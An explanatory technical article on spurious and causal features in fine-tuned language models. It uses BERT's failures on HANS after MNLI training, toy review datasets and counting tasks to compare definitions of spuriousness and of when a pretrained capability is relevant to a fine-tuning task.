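# Spurious and causal features in fine-tuning, and which pretrained capabilities count as relevant

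## Fine-tuning, features and the data a model has not seen

Fine-tuning is the further training of a machine-learning model after a first, much broader round of training. A developer collects a fairly small set of examples of one task, with the right answers, and adjusts a general-purpose model until its answers match. The examples rarely define the task completely, because several properties of the inputs may correlate with the right answers in the collected set. Some of these properties no longer correlate with the right answers on other inputs. Researchers call them spurious features, and a model that depends on one can pass its tests and then fail in use. How well the model performs also depends on what it could already do before fine-tuning.

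A well-documented failure of this kind comes from natural language inference, where a model must decide whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The standard training set is MNLI, the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference dataset, with about 393,000 sentence pairs. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, a language model Google had released the year before, on MNLI, and it scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. They then tested it on HANS, 30,000 pairs they generated from templates so that word overlap would often point to the wrong answer. BERT's accuracy was 0% on pairs where the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, compared with 50% for guessing. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) gives the example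 of "the lawyer followed the judge", which BERT treated as entailing "the judge followed the lawyer" because all the words of the second sentence appear in the first.

People also find some HANS items hard, but their errors follow a different pattern from BERT's. Three linguists averaged 97% accuracy and online crowd workers 76%. The crowd workers did about equally well whether or not the right answer was entailment, while almost all of BERT's errors were on items where the right answer was non-entailment.

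The training data explain much of this. Lovering and colleagues report that 90% of overlapping MNLI pairs are labeled "entailment". McCoy and colleagues originally counted 2,158 training pairs that fit the rule "full overlap means entailment" and 261 that break it. The 261 are weaker evidence against the rule than they look, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care", "I care"). A model could fit those by adding a second crude rule about negation and keeping the first. The failure has also been reproduced. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that an ordinarily trained BERT scored 84.6% on MNLI but 9.5% (±9.8 points) on the HANS pairs where the words overlap and the premise does not entail the hypothesis.

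### Pretraining, fine-tuning and LoRA

Pretraining is the first, broad training of a model on a very large dataset. BERT's main pretraining task was to fill in words that the trainers had masked out of ordinary text, while most current language models learn to predict the next piece of text. Doing well at either task requires a good deal of grammar and general knowledge, although neither task is about inference between sentences.

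Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller dataset for a particular purpose. McCoy and colleagues put a small classifier on top of BERT, to output one of the three labels, and trained the classifier and BERT's own weights together on MNLI. (The weights are the adjustable numbers that determine what a network computes.)

Pretraining and fine-tuning both use gradient descent. A loss function measures how far the model's outputs are from the right answers on some examples, and its gradient points in the direction of weight change that would raise the loss fastest. Training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction and repeats: θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old), where θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for the step size.

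The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Fine-tuning usually uses a low learning rate (0.00002 is common for BERT) and makes only a few passes through the data, so the model's weights tend to end up close to their pretrained values.

Updating every weight of a large model is expensive, so many developers now use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). It freezes each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and trains only an addition to it, the product BA of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes W₀x + BAx. For a 12,288 × 12,288 matrix and thin matrices of rank 2, this means training about 49,000 numbers instead of 151 million. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pretrained model.

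In either version, the gradient at each step depends only on the current weights and the examples in the training set. Fine-tuning still changes the model's outputs on inputs outside that set, because the model uses the same weights for every input. The rest of the subject concerns the direction of that change.

### Target features, spurious features and the four-cell grid

A feature is a property of an input that a model can detect and use, such as its language or sentiment. Lovering and colleagues treat a feature as a yes-or-no function of a sentence. They call a feature t a target feature if t(x) is enough to determine the correct label for every possible input x, including inputs outside the training data. They call any other feature spurious. In practice, "spurious" also implies that the feature predicts the label in the training data, since otherwise training would not lead a model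 to use it. A target feature is usually also causal, meaning that changing it would change the correct label, though researchers disagree about what "causal" should require.

Suppose that a developer wants a classifier that separates computer code from ordinary prose. All the code she has collected has Spanish comments and variable names, and all the prose is in English. Being code is the target feature and being in Spanish is the spurious one. Two yes-or-no features make four kinds of input:

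| | Code (target feature present) | Prose (target feature absent) |
|---|---|---|
| **Spanish (spurious feature present)** | Both: Spanish code, in the training data | Spurious only: Spanish prose, left out |
| **English (spurious feature absent)** | Target only: English code, left out | Neither: English prose, in the training data |

Code is the target feature and Spanish the spurious one only because of the classifier's purpose, which the labels in the two filled cells do not record. A developer who wanted a language detector could use the same passages with the same labels, and the two features would swap roles.

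The lawyer and judge example belongs in the spurious-only cell because the words overlap but there is no entailment. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, recounted the MNLI training pairs with full overlap and found 2,139 labelled entailment, 69 neutral and 172 contradiction. The spurious-only cell therefore contains 241 of the 391,722 training pairs. The target-only cell contains some 128,000 entailed pairs that lack full overlap, so a model fine-tuned on MNLI has to recognise most entailment by means other than overlap. The shortcut (a learned rule based on a spurious feature) is to also answer "entailment" whenever the words overlap.

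### Sample, support and the wider distribution

A distribution assigns a probability to each possible input, and its support is the set of inputs with a probability above zero. The fine-tuning sample is the set of examples the developer trains on. The fine-tuning distribution is the wider distribution she takes the sample to represent. In the example, the sample covers two of the four cells, but the distribution's support covers all four because she expects the classifier to receive English code and Spanish prose once it is in use.

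The gap must come from how she collected the data, because chance would almost never produce it. If the four cells were equally common and she picked 100 passages at random, the probability that all of them would land in the two filled cells would be one half to the power of 100, or less than one in 10³⁰. Her passages come from a narrower distribution that contains only Spanish code and English prose, so more data from the same source would not fill the gap. McCoy and colleagues suspected a similar problem in MNLI, where pairs that break the overlap rule are scarce even though the texts span several genres. They conjectured that any inference dataset written by crowd workers would have the same defect.

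Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, set out the usual notation. A training set D of input-label pairs comes from a distribution P_train, and the model later receives inputs from a different distribution, P_OOD (for "out of distribution"). The model's robustness is its expected accuracy on P_OOD. They note that standard supervised learning gives no formal guarantee of this accuracy. In the running example, P_train is the two-cell distribution, and any later input from the other two cells is a distribution shift, even if the developer had such inputs in mind from the start.

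### Why an ordinary test set misses a shortcut

The usual check on a fine-tuned model is to hold back part of the collected data and measure accuracy on it after training. This detects a model that has only memorised its training examples, but not one that has learned a shortcut, because in the held-back passages, as in the training data, all the code is Spanish and all the prose is English.

Exactly four rules built from the two features give the right answer on both filled cells. They come apart only on the cells that the developer left out:

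| The model answers "code" when the passage is | Spanish code | English prose | Spanish prose | English code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code | right | right | right | right |
| Spanish | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| both code and Spanish | right | right | right | wrong |
| code, Spanish or both | right | right | wrong | right |

All four rules score 100% on the held-back data, however large the test set. If the four cells are equally common when the model is in use, the first rule stays at 100%, the second drops to 50% and the last two drop to 75%. A tester needs examples from both missing cells to tell which rule the model has learned, so Lovering and colleagues report the error rate on each cell separately. BERT fine-tuned on MNLI behaves most like the rule in the last row.

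The training loss also does little to distinguish the intended rule from a spurious one. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write this as L_D(θ_true) ≈ L_D(θ_spurious), meaning that weights implementing either rule have nearly the same loss on the training set D. They built an arithmetic task in which every training example has the numbers y − 2 and y + 2 as its input and y as its answer, so "add two to the first number" and "subtract two from the second" both always work. Given 17 and 5 as a test, the first rule yields 19 and the second 3. After plain fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, gave answers that matched the first rule on 65.3% of such tests and the second on 34.7%, although the training data favored neither.

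Real datasets rarely contain an exact tie, but a near-tie is almost as hard to detect. At the rate that Zhang and Pavlick counted, MNLI's development set of 9,815 pairs would contain about six with full overlap and a label other than entailment. Getting all six wrong would lower a model's accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the starting weights of the classifier and the order of the examples. Scores on the development set ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, a spread wide enough to hide the loss from the shortcut. On the subject-object swaps in HANS, the same 100 models scored from 0% to 66%, so models with nearly identical MNLI scores handled word order quite differently.

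Zhang and Pavlick also tested the case where both off-diagonal cells are empty. They started with versions of Llama-2-7B, most of which they had already fine-tuned on MNLI. They then trained these models on machine-written pairs, filtered so that every entailed pair had full overlap and no other pair did. Accuracy on the HANS pairs with overlap but no entailment fell towards zero as training continued.

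Sometimes the shortcut even raises the test score. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) describes a small model, ELECTRA-Small, trained on SNLI, an older inference dataset, with the premise removed from every pair. Nobody can judge whether a premise implies a hypothesis from the hypothesis alone, yet the model reached 61.6% accuracy, where always giving the same label would score 33.3%. Certain wordings in the hypotheses go with certain labels, and this cue is as useful on the test set as in training. Similar cues still affect scores in recent models. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) reports on eight large language models tested on 368 newly written items, which none of them can have seen, with words deleted from the sentences. All eight kept more of their accuracy on items in MNLI's style than on items free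 of such cues. Because words were missing, the results are weaker evidence of how the models handle intact sentences.

BERT may still have been able to tell who followed whom. Other researchers had found that the same pretrained BERT did well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires some grasp of which noun is the subject, and Lovering and colleagues cite work that recovered the roles of doer and receiver from BERT's internal representations with over 90% accuracy. McCoy and colleagues concluded that BERT most likely had the information and that MNLI did not make clear how it bears on inference. That is reasonable, but researchers can often decode information from a network that the network doesn't use. Results from SPINN, an older model that takes a parse tree as part of its input, also complicate the conclusion about MNLI. SPINN did better than two other older models on some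 HANS categories after training on the same MNLI pairs, so the dataset must contain some signal against the shortcuts.

A fine-tuned model's failure on unfamiliar inputs therefore raises two separate questions. Which of the features that fit the sample does the model use? And did the pretrained model have the capability the task needs across the wider distribution, or only one that happens to fit the sample?

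## What makes a feature causal or spurious

Researchers define causal and spurious features in at least four ways, and the same feature can be spurious under one definition and causal under another. As a toy example, suppose two websites each publish 1,000 film reviews. Every review is one of four short sentences, and the task is to label each review positive or negative.

| | "It was good" (positive) | "It wasn't bad" (positive) | "It was bad" (negative) | "It wasn't good" (negative) | Negative share of reviews with "wasn't" |
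|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **American site** | 450 | 50 | 300 | 200 | 80% |
| **British site** | 300 | 300 | 300 | 100 | 25% |

Each review also names a film. On the American site, half the reviews are about *Titanic*, and 90% of those are positive, compared with 10% of the rest. On the British site, sentiment does not depend on the film. A developer fine-tunes a classifier on the American reviews and wants it to work on both sites.

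### Predicting the label everywhere

Under the definition Lovering and colleagues use, "wasn't" is spurious because it does not determine the label in every case. Across the two sites, 350 reviews contain it and are positive. The adjective and the film's title are also spurious. The only target feature in the table is whether a review contains exactly one of "wasn't" and "bad". If it does, the review is negative.

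This predictive definition is easy to apply when researchers generate sentences from a grammar, because they know what determines the label. In ordinary language, it makes almost every feature spurious. Matt Gardner and colleagues propose that all correlations between single words and labels are spurious, because context can reverse the effect of any word. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that these correlations differ in kind. If "pizza" and "amazing" both go with positive restaurant reviews, it is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but hard to imagine ones who use "amazing" as a criticism.

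The definition also includes features unrelated to meaning. Suppose both sites print a red border around every negative review. The border predicts the label perfectly over the whole distribution, so it is a target feature. A classifier that used only the border would make no mistakes until one of the sites changed its design.

### Editing one feature at a time

The interventional definition asks what would happen to the label if someone changed the feature and nothing else. Researchers work this out with a causal graph, which has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, draw one for text classification, in which a common cause such as the writer influences all the words and some of the words influence the label. For the toy reviews it has three branches:

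- writer → film title
- writer → "was" or "wasn't" → label
- writer → adjective → label

There is no arrow from the title to the label, but the two still correlate on the American site because most people who write about *Titanic* there liked the film. This is confounding, in which a common cause influences both the feature and the label, so they correlate although neither affects the other. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a search engine that returns mostly positive reviews of famous films. According to the survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a spurious correlation in statistics is one that comes from confounding or coincidence.

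Computer scientist Judea Pearl's do-operator notation distinguishes observing a feature from setting it. P(negative | wasn't) is the share of reviews containing "wasn't" that are negative. P(negative | do(wasn't)) is the share of all reviews that would be negative if an editor put "wasn't" into every review and left the other words alone. In the graph, this edit deletes the arrow from the writer to the verb, because the writer no longer chooses the verb.

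Retitling every American review *Titanic* would leave 50% of them positive, the same as before. Putting "wasn't" into every review would make the 650 with "good" negative and the 350 with "bad" positive:

P(negative | do(wasn't)) = P(good) × P(negative | wasn't, good) + P(bad) × P(negative | wasn't, bad) = 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 0 = 0.65

Putting "was" into every review would make only 35% negative, so the verb is causal and the title isn't. The 65% is below the 80% in the table because American reviewers who write "wasn't" choose "good" more often than the others do, so confounding accounts for part of the raw correlation. Joshi and colleagues point out that real data often mix causation and confounding. In natural language inference, a negation word changes what a sentence means, and crowd workers also tend to negate the premise when asked to write a contradiction.

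A causal feature may have no correlation with the label. Eisenstein shows this with a small grammar for restaurant reviews, and the same holds for films. If each of the four sentences made up 250 of the 1,000 reviews, half of the reviews with "was" and half of those with "wasn't" would be negative. The verb alone would not help predict the label, yet changing it in any review would flip that review's label.

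### Necessary but not sufficient

"Wasn't" is thus causal under the interventional definition and spurious under the predictive one. Joshi and colleagues describe features of this kind with two quantities. The probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that replacing the feature would change the label, in examples that have both the feature and the label. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the probability that adding the feature would produce the label, in examples that have neither. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, while negation words, in their classification, have a high PN and a low PS. Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS, which makes both features spurious, even though a good model has to use the negation and should ignore the director's name.

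The formula fits the toy reviews less well. Every positive review without "wasn't" is "It was good", and adding the word makes it negative. PS is therefore 1, so the formula counts "wasn't" as not spurious, even though the rule "wasn't means negative" fails on every "It wasn't bad" review. PS would be lower in longer reviews, because a "not" may appear in a clause that doesn't affect the overall sentiment.

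The distinction matters for training. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, on versions of MNLI with two spurious features. Word overlap has a high PN, since replacing an overlapping word usually breaks the entailment. The other feature, "!!" added to the end of some hypotheses, is irrelevant to the label. They balanced the labels within each group of examples, trained on one group and tested on the other. Accuracy barely depended on "!!", but models trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap pairs, even though overlap and label were uncorrelated in training. In another experiment, they used repeated projection to remove each feature from the model's internal representations. Accuracy fell only slightly when they removed "!!" but fell a lot when they removed overlap. The comparison isn't entirely clean, because they added "!!" artificially, while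 natural overlap comes with many other differences between sentences.

Their results also bear on HANS, the test set on which BERT did poorly. To test whether a model relies only on a necessary feature, researchers have to hold that feature fixed and change its context, which introduces other features. On pairs with high overlap but no entailment, BERT scored 12.9% in HANS and 82.5% in MNLI's development set. RoBERTa-large scored 56.2% and 93.6%. The HANS pairs contain constructions that are rare in MNLI, so some errors that seem to come from a shortcut may instead come from unfamiliar grammar.

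### Invariance across environments

A developer usually cannot change a feature in the world and see whether the label changes, but she may have data from several environments, or sets of conditions, such as the two review sites. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) shows how to use such data to look for causes. If S is the set of all direct causes of a label Y, the distribution of Y given S is the same in every environment, provided that nothing intervenes on Y itself. In symbols, Yᵉ = g(X_Sᵉ, εᵉ), where e is the environment, and the function g and the distribution of the noise ε are the same in every environment. The paper mostly assumes that no hidden variable confounds the label with its causes.

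The method tests every subset of the features for this property and keeps only the features that all the passing subsets share. In the toy data, "wasn't" fails alone because it goes with a negative label 80% of the time on one site and 25% on the other. "Good" also fails alone, since it goes with a positive label 69% of the time on the American site and 75% on the British one, and so does the title. The verb and adjective together determine the label on both sites, so that pair passes. The pair still passes with the title added, but no subset passes without both the verb and the adjective, so the method correctly returns those two. "Wasn't" therefore belongs to the causal set even though it is spurious as a predictor on its own.

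*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) extended the idea to inputs such as images, where there is no list of variables to test. The goal is to find a representation Φ of the input for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. For common loss functions, this means that the expected label given Φ(X) is the same in every environment. If cows stand on grass in 80% of the cow pictures from one country and 90% of those from another, the varying correlation shows that the background is spurious.

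"Invariant Risk Minimization" illustrates the danger of ordinary training with three variables: a cause X₁, a label Y equal to X₁ plus noise, and an effect X₂ equal to Y plus noise of variance 1. X₁ and the noise in Y both have variance σ², which is 10 in the first training environment and 20 in the second. A regression of Y on both variables gives X₁ a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1), which is 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. X₂ gets more weight because less noise separates it from Y. But if something later sets X₂ to a million, the regression's predictions become useless. Only the regression on X₁ alone has the same coefficient, 1, in both environments and still works when X₂ is changed.

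If both sites print the red border, it passes the test on its own even though it is spurious. It shares no feature with the pair of verb and adjective, which also passes, so the method of Peters and colleagues returns an empty set. *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) addresses the general problem and proposes a further filter to remove spurious features that are invariant across the training environments. Training can check invariance only on the environments at hand, which are a subset of those the model may meet, as *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) makes explicit. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that a model can match the best invariant predictor on almost all the training data, nearly satisfy the invariance condition, and still do about as badly as an ordinarily trained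 model in an environment far from the training ones.

### Counterfactual invariance and labels that cause the text

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) compares different versions of the same input instead of different environments. Let Z be something that should not influence the prediction, such as a film's genre, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had been z. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′. For instance, replacing "Adam Sandler" with "Hugh Grant" in a review should leave the predicted star rating unchanged.

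In the toy data, a developer would choose the title as Z. If she chose the verb instead, a classifier could pass only by giving "It was good" and "It wasn't good" the same label. The definition does not determine which choice is right, so she has to know beforehand which changes should be irrelevant.

Counterfactual invariance does help with a case that is awkward for the interventional definition. So far the label has depended on the words, as when an annotator judges the sentiment of a review. If the label is instead the star rating that the reviewer gave the film, the rating came first and influenced the words. Veitch and colleagues call this the anticausal direction. Deleting "n't" from the published review would not change the number of stars, so strictly no word in the review causes its label, even though the words are the classifier's only input. Counterfactual invariance still makes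 sense here because it concerns the classifier's output, not the true label. Eisenstein adds that researchers can often defend either direction for the same task, depending on whether they think of the writer or the annotator.

The direction also determines what a developer can check in ordinary data, where she never sees two versions of the same review. Veitch and colleagues prove that a counterfactually invariant classifier leaves one of two statistical traces:

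- If the label causes the text, f(X) is independent of Z given Y. Among positive reviews, the outputs have the same distribution for *Titanic* as for other films, and likewise among negative ones.
- If the text causes the label and confounding links Z to the label, f(X) is independent of Z outright. The outputs have the same distribution for *Titanic* as for other films overall.

The conditions usually conflict. On the American site, a perfect classifier meets the first but fails the second, because it classifies 90% of the *Titanic* reviews as positive. It fails the second even if annotators supplied the labels. The proof assumes that the part of the text unaffected by Z is statistically independent of Z, but in the toy data the adjectives vary with the title. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases their method discards more information than it should.

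They fine-tuned BERT with a penalty for violating one condition or the other. On clothing reviews from Amazon, an anticausal case, they planted a spurious signal in the words "the" and "a". After training with the matching penalty, changing the signal flipped 1.4% of predictions. With the mismatched penalty, it flipped at least 2.8%, and accuracy fell much more. When Z was the natural sentiment of a review and the label was its product category, the mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to changes in Z.

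They also applied the method to negation words in MNLI, which they treat as anticausal because the annotators wrote sentences to fit a given label. The matching penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and negation, but the other penalty did not help. This is consistent with the finding that models need negation words, because the penalty does not force a model to ignore them. Any perfect classifier's predictions are independent of Z given Y, including those of a classifier that uses negation correctly. A model can therefore pass the check without being counterfactually invariant.

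Full invariance can also be too strict. Veitch and colleagues consider predicting how many readers will find a product review helpful. Enthusiastic reviewers may write longer, more detailed reviews, which readers find more helpful. A classifier that is invariant to sentiment must ignore this extra detail, even if it is predictive in every environment.

### Whether "spurious" depends on intention

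The definitions give different answers mainly because they concern different sets of inputs. For the toy data, with labels from annotators, the results are:

| Feature | Fixes the label on both sites | Editing it can change the label | Same relation to the label on both sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film title | no | no | no |
| "Was" or "wasn't" | no | yes | only together with the adjective |
| Verb and adjective together | yes | yes | yes |
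| Red border | yes | no | yes |

If the developer added reviews with the border removed at random, the border would have "no" in all three columns. The predictive and invariance tests detect a non-causal feature only if it varies independently of the label in some of the chosen inputs.

Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, argue that the choice of what to count as spurious mostly reflects what developers want. Of the 287 papers they reviewed, only 12 (4%) defined spuriousness in causal terms. More often, the papers called a correlation spurious because it would not generalise (44%), was irrelevant to the task (36%), was harmful (28%) or was not one that a human would use (18%), and some gave several of these reasons. A feature can be useful for prediction without being causal. The height of the tides and the brightness of the night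 both follow the phase of the moon, so each reliably helps to predict the other without affecting it. Developers may also not want a model to use a correlation even when it is real. Online comments that mention minority groups are more often abusive, but a toxicity filter that used this correlation would flag harmless comments that mention those groups.

Arjovsky and colleagues describe invariance as "a statistically testable quantity", which gives grounds for a reply. Whether "wasn't" predicts the label equally well on two sites does not depend on anyone's intention. Bell and Wang answer that someone must first choose the environments. No rule holds in every conceivable distribution, so if every environment were allowed, every correlation would be spurious. Arjovsky and colleagues allow only environments that result from valid interventions, but deciding which interventions are valid requires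 a causal graph, which is almost never known in practice.

The earlier example of Spanish code and English prose suggests that both positions are partly right. To test for invariance, the developer needs an environment that contains, say, Spanish prose, and she has to label it. If she wants a code detector, she will give Spanish prose the same label as English prose, and the language feature will fail the test. If she wants a language detector, she will give it the same label as Spanish code, and the code feature will fail. Her intention determines the environments and the labels, but once she has chosen them, the test is objective.

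### What one training environment can identify

Most fine-tuning datasets are not divided into environments, so an invariance test has nothing to compare. Peters and colleagues note that if all environments are identical, many sets of features pass the test. If the variables also follow a joint Gaussian distribution, every set passes, including the empty set, so their method identifies no causes. Developers sometimes create this problem by shuffling data from several sources. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that this standard practice destroys the information about which correlations vary between sources.

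One environment can be enough if the developer knows more about how the data arose. The 65% for do(wasn't) came from the American reviews alone, but the calculation relied on three assumptions: the graph was right, the adjective was the only other cause of the label, and every combination of verb and adjective appeared in the data. The Spanish code example violates the third assumption because two of the four combinations never appear in its sample.

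A hidden confounder is a different obstacle. In *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) take the case of a model that learns to treat "Amazon" as a sign of positive sentiment and later meets Amazon reviews that are mostly negative. With an unobserved variable u that influences both the text x and the label y, the prediction breaks down as

p(y | x) = Σ_u p(y | x, u) p(u | x)

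In their setting, p(y | x, u) is the same in training and in use, while p(u | x) may change. Since u is unobserved, the two factors cannot be estimated separately from the training data, and the graph alone does not make p(y | do(x)) identifiable. To identify it, Yu and colleagues also assume that the pretrained and fine-tuned representations of a text share a stable component, that the shift does not change this component, and that surface features affect the label only through it. Their fine-tuning method relies on these assumptions, but they caution that do(x) may not be well defined for raw text and that natural language may not literally follow their graph.

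Other methods make different assumptions. The method of Veitch and colleagues needs only one environment, but the developer has to name Z, measure it or a proxy for it, and know whether the label causes the text. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes ZIN, a method that uses auxiliary information about each example to divide one dataset into environments. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) treats the curation of the dataset as the confounder and estimates the spurious factor from the weights of a fine-tuned model. It assumes that this factor is consistent across examples and outweighs a more varied task signal in the gradient. The developer cannot confirm any of these assumptions from the American reviews alone. She would need reviews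 from somewhere else, or knowledge of how people wrote and labelled the ones she has.

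## When a pretrained capability is relevant to a fine-tuning task

What a model can learn from a small fine-tuning sample depends on what it could already compute. If it can already recognise the sentiment of a review, fine-tuning only has to connect that ability to the requested label. Otherwise, training has to create the ability from the sample or build on something simpler, such as detecting the word "not". *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2024) defines what it means for a model to have a capability and for that capability to be relevant to a task. Its experiments mostly use small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) on artificial tasks, because it is unclear which capabilities a large language model has.

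### Having a capability

The definition starts from a set X of possible inputs and a pretraining dataset D_PT. Each input x = (x_i, x_d) consists of an identifier x_i, which determines which capability the model should use, and the data x_d to use it on. In a request to a chatbot, "Is this review positive?" would be the identifier and the review would be the data. In one set of experiments, the identifier consists of special symbols at the start of each input that specify a type of task, such as counting, and its target, such as the letter a. The string "bacab" with the identifier "count, a" has the answer 2.

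The capability C is a surjective function f_C from data to outputs, meaning that some data produces each value in its set of outputs. If C is counting a's, f_C takes a string and returns the number of a's in it. The definition applies on a sub-domain X_C, a chosen set of inputs that all have the identifier i_C.

Finally, there is a linear readout, Read_l. To obtain one, a researcher runs the pretraining data through the model M, records the numbers that the network computes at layer l, and trains a single linear layer to predict the answer from them. A model with L layers possesses the capability C if

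for all x in X_C, there is a layer l ≤ L such that Read_l(M(x)) = f_C(x_d).

A model can therefore have a capability that never shows in its output. If a network counts the a's in a string in its middle layers and then prints something else, a readout from those layers will still recover the count. The readout is linear so that it can do little of the computation itself, but counting may be simple enough for it to do anyway. If it received the activations for every letter at once, it could count the a's by adding one for each. The test is informative about counting only if the readout receives activations from a single position in the string. As written, the formula also allows a different layer for each input, but Jain and colleagues trained a readout after each block of the network and scored each one separately.

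Jain and colleagues explain why the definition includes a domain with the example of an 8-bit adder, a circuit that adds numbers from 0 to 255. If someone enters 300 + 5 and the circuit drops the ninth bit of 300, it adds 44 and 5 and returns 49, and nothing about this answer shows that it is wrong. Similarly, a language model may recognise sentiment in one language and fail in another. Researchers have to choose the domain independently of the model's results. Otherwise they could include only the inputs on which the model succeeds and credit it with almost any capability. The words "for all" in the definition mean that a single misread review would disqualify a sentiment classifier on the domain of English reviews. Jain and colleagues call their definition idealised and don't expect every capability of a pretrained model to fit it exactly.

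### Strong and weak relevance

The second definition compares the wider fine-tuning distribution, P_FT, with a narrower one, P_FT,E, which covers only part of its support and supplies the fine-tuning dataset D_FT. Suppose that fine-tuning on D_FT, which must be far smaller than the pretraining dataset, can turn f_C into a combined function g ∘ f_C. This function first computes f_C and then applies g to the result. Suppose also that it gives the correct output for every input from P_FT,E. Then the capability C is

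- **strongly relevant** if g ∘ f_C is also correct for every input from P_FT, and
- **weakly relevant** if it isn't.

In the example of Spanish code and English prose, P_FT covers all four combinations of language and content, while P_FT,E covers only the two that the developer collected. The ability to recognise code is strongly relevant, and the ability to recognise Spanish is weakly relevant.

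Jain and colleagues call P_FT,E an "empirical distribution", which usually means the collected examples themselves, each with equal probability. Under that meaning, a function that only gives each training string its own serial number would be weakly relevant to any task, because g could be a table listing the answer for each serial number. If P_FT,E is the narrower source from which the examples came, g also has to work on new examples from that source, which rules out memorisation but still allows shortcuts.

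The definition has no name for a third kind of capability, one from which no g can produce the right answers even on the sample. Jain and colleagues think a pretrained model is unlikely to lack relevant capabilities entirely, because large pretraining datasets probably overlap with the fine-tuning distribution.

In their example, a model has to continue a passage that begins "The movie was definitely not bad" in keeping with its narrative. A model that recognises the sentiment continues with mild criticism of the plot and praise for the twists and action, while a model that only detects negation words complains that such films are a waste of resources. Recognising sentiment is the strongly relevant capability, and detecting negation words is the weakly relevant one.

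When a pretrained model had a weakly relevant capability, Jain and colleagues could often find specific neurons or layers in the later half of the network that seemed to compute g. They call g a "wrapper" in these cases because the original capability remained underneath it, and the models performed their old task again once it was removed.

### A counting example

Suppose a model can count the a's in a string, and a developer fine-tunes it to count b's. Every string in her sample happens to have exactly one more b than it has a's. If f(x) is the number of a's, the wrapper g(n) = n + 1 gives the right answer on the whole sample. Jain and colleagues use this task in their experiments, and in their general form the difference can be any constant q.

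| String | Number of a's, f(x) | Wrapper's answer, f(x) + 1 | Number of b's | Fits the sample's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bcd | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| abb | 1 | 2 | 2 | yes |
| babcab | 2 | 3 | 3 | yes |
| acd | 1 | 2 | 0 | no |
| aabaa | 4 | 5 | 1 | no |

The last string has four a's and one b, and the wrapped model answers 5. It is right only when a string has exactly one more b than a, which happens in about 22% of random nine-letter strings made from the letters a to i.

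No other choice of g would solve the problem. "Abb" and "acd" each contain one a, so any function of the number of a's gives both strings the same answer, but the correct answers are 2 and 0. In general, some g fits a set of inputs if and only if f never assigns the same value to two inputs with different correct answers. The number of a's meets this condition on the sample but not on the wider set of strings, so the ability to count a's is weakly relevant. The number of b's meets it on both, with a g that leaves the count unchanged.

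A pretrained model may have either ability or both, and Jain and colleagues control which by varying the pretraining data. In one setting, 30% of the counting examples ask for the number of b's. In another, only 0.1% do, which may be too few for the model to learn to count them.

### When the correlation is imperfect

Jain and colleagues also use fine-tuning samples in which the pattern holds for only 50% or 80% of the strings. Such a sample will normally contain pairs like "abb" and "acd", which have the same number of a's but different correct answers, so no function of the number of a's is right on all of it. Under the definition, the ability to count a's is not even weakly relevant, although it still leads to the right answer most of the time. When discussing their experiments, Jain and colleagues use the term more loosely. For one group of models, they treat the ability to count a's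 as weakly relevant whenever the pattern holds for any of the strings.

Negation words raise the same difficulty because they often, but not always, accompany negative sentiment. In the toy reviews from the American site, the best rule based only on "wasn't" labels 650 of the 1,000 reviews correctly. Strictly speaking, detecting "wasn't" has no relevance to that task.

One way to repair the definition, which Jain and colleagues do not propose, is to grade relevance by accuracy. Let y(x) be the correct output, and let G be the set of functions g that count as admissible. The grade of a capability on a distribution P is the best accuracy that any admissible g achieves:

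A_P(f) = max over g in G of Pr(g(f(x)) = y(x)), with x drawn from P.

Each capability then has one grade on the sample's distribution and another on the wider one. In the counting task, let the wider distribution consist of random nine-letter strings from a to i, and let the patterned strings be those that contain one more b than a. If G includes every function, the grades are:

| What g receives | All strings patterned | 80% patterned, 20% random | All strings random |
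|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of b's** | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Number of a's** | 100% | 85% | 40% |
| **Nothing (always answers 1)** | 61% | 57% | 39% |

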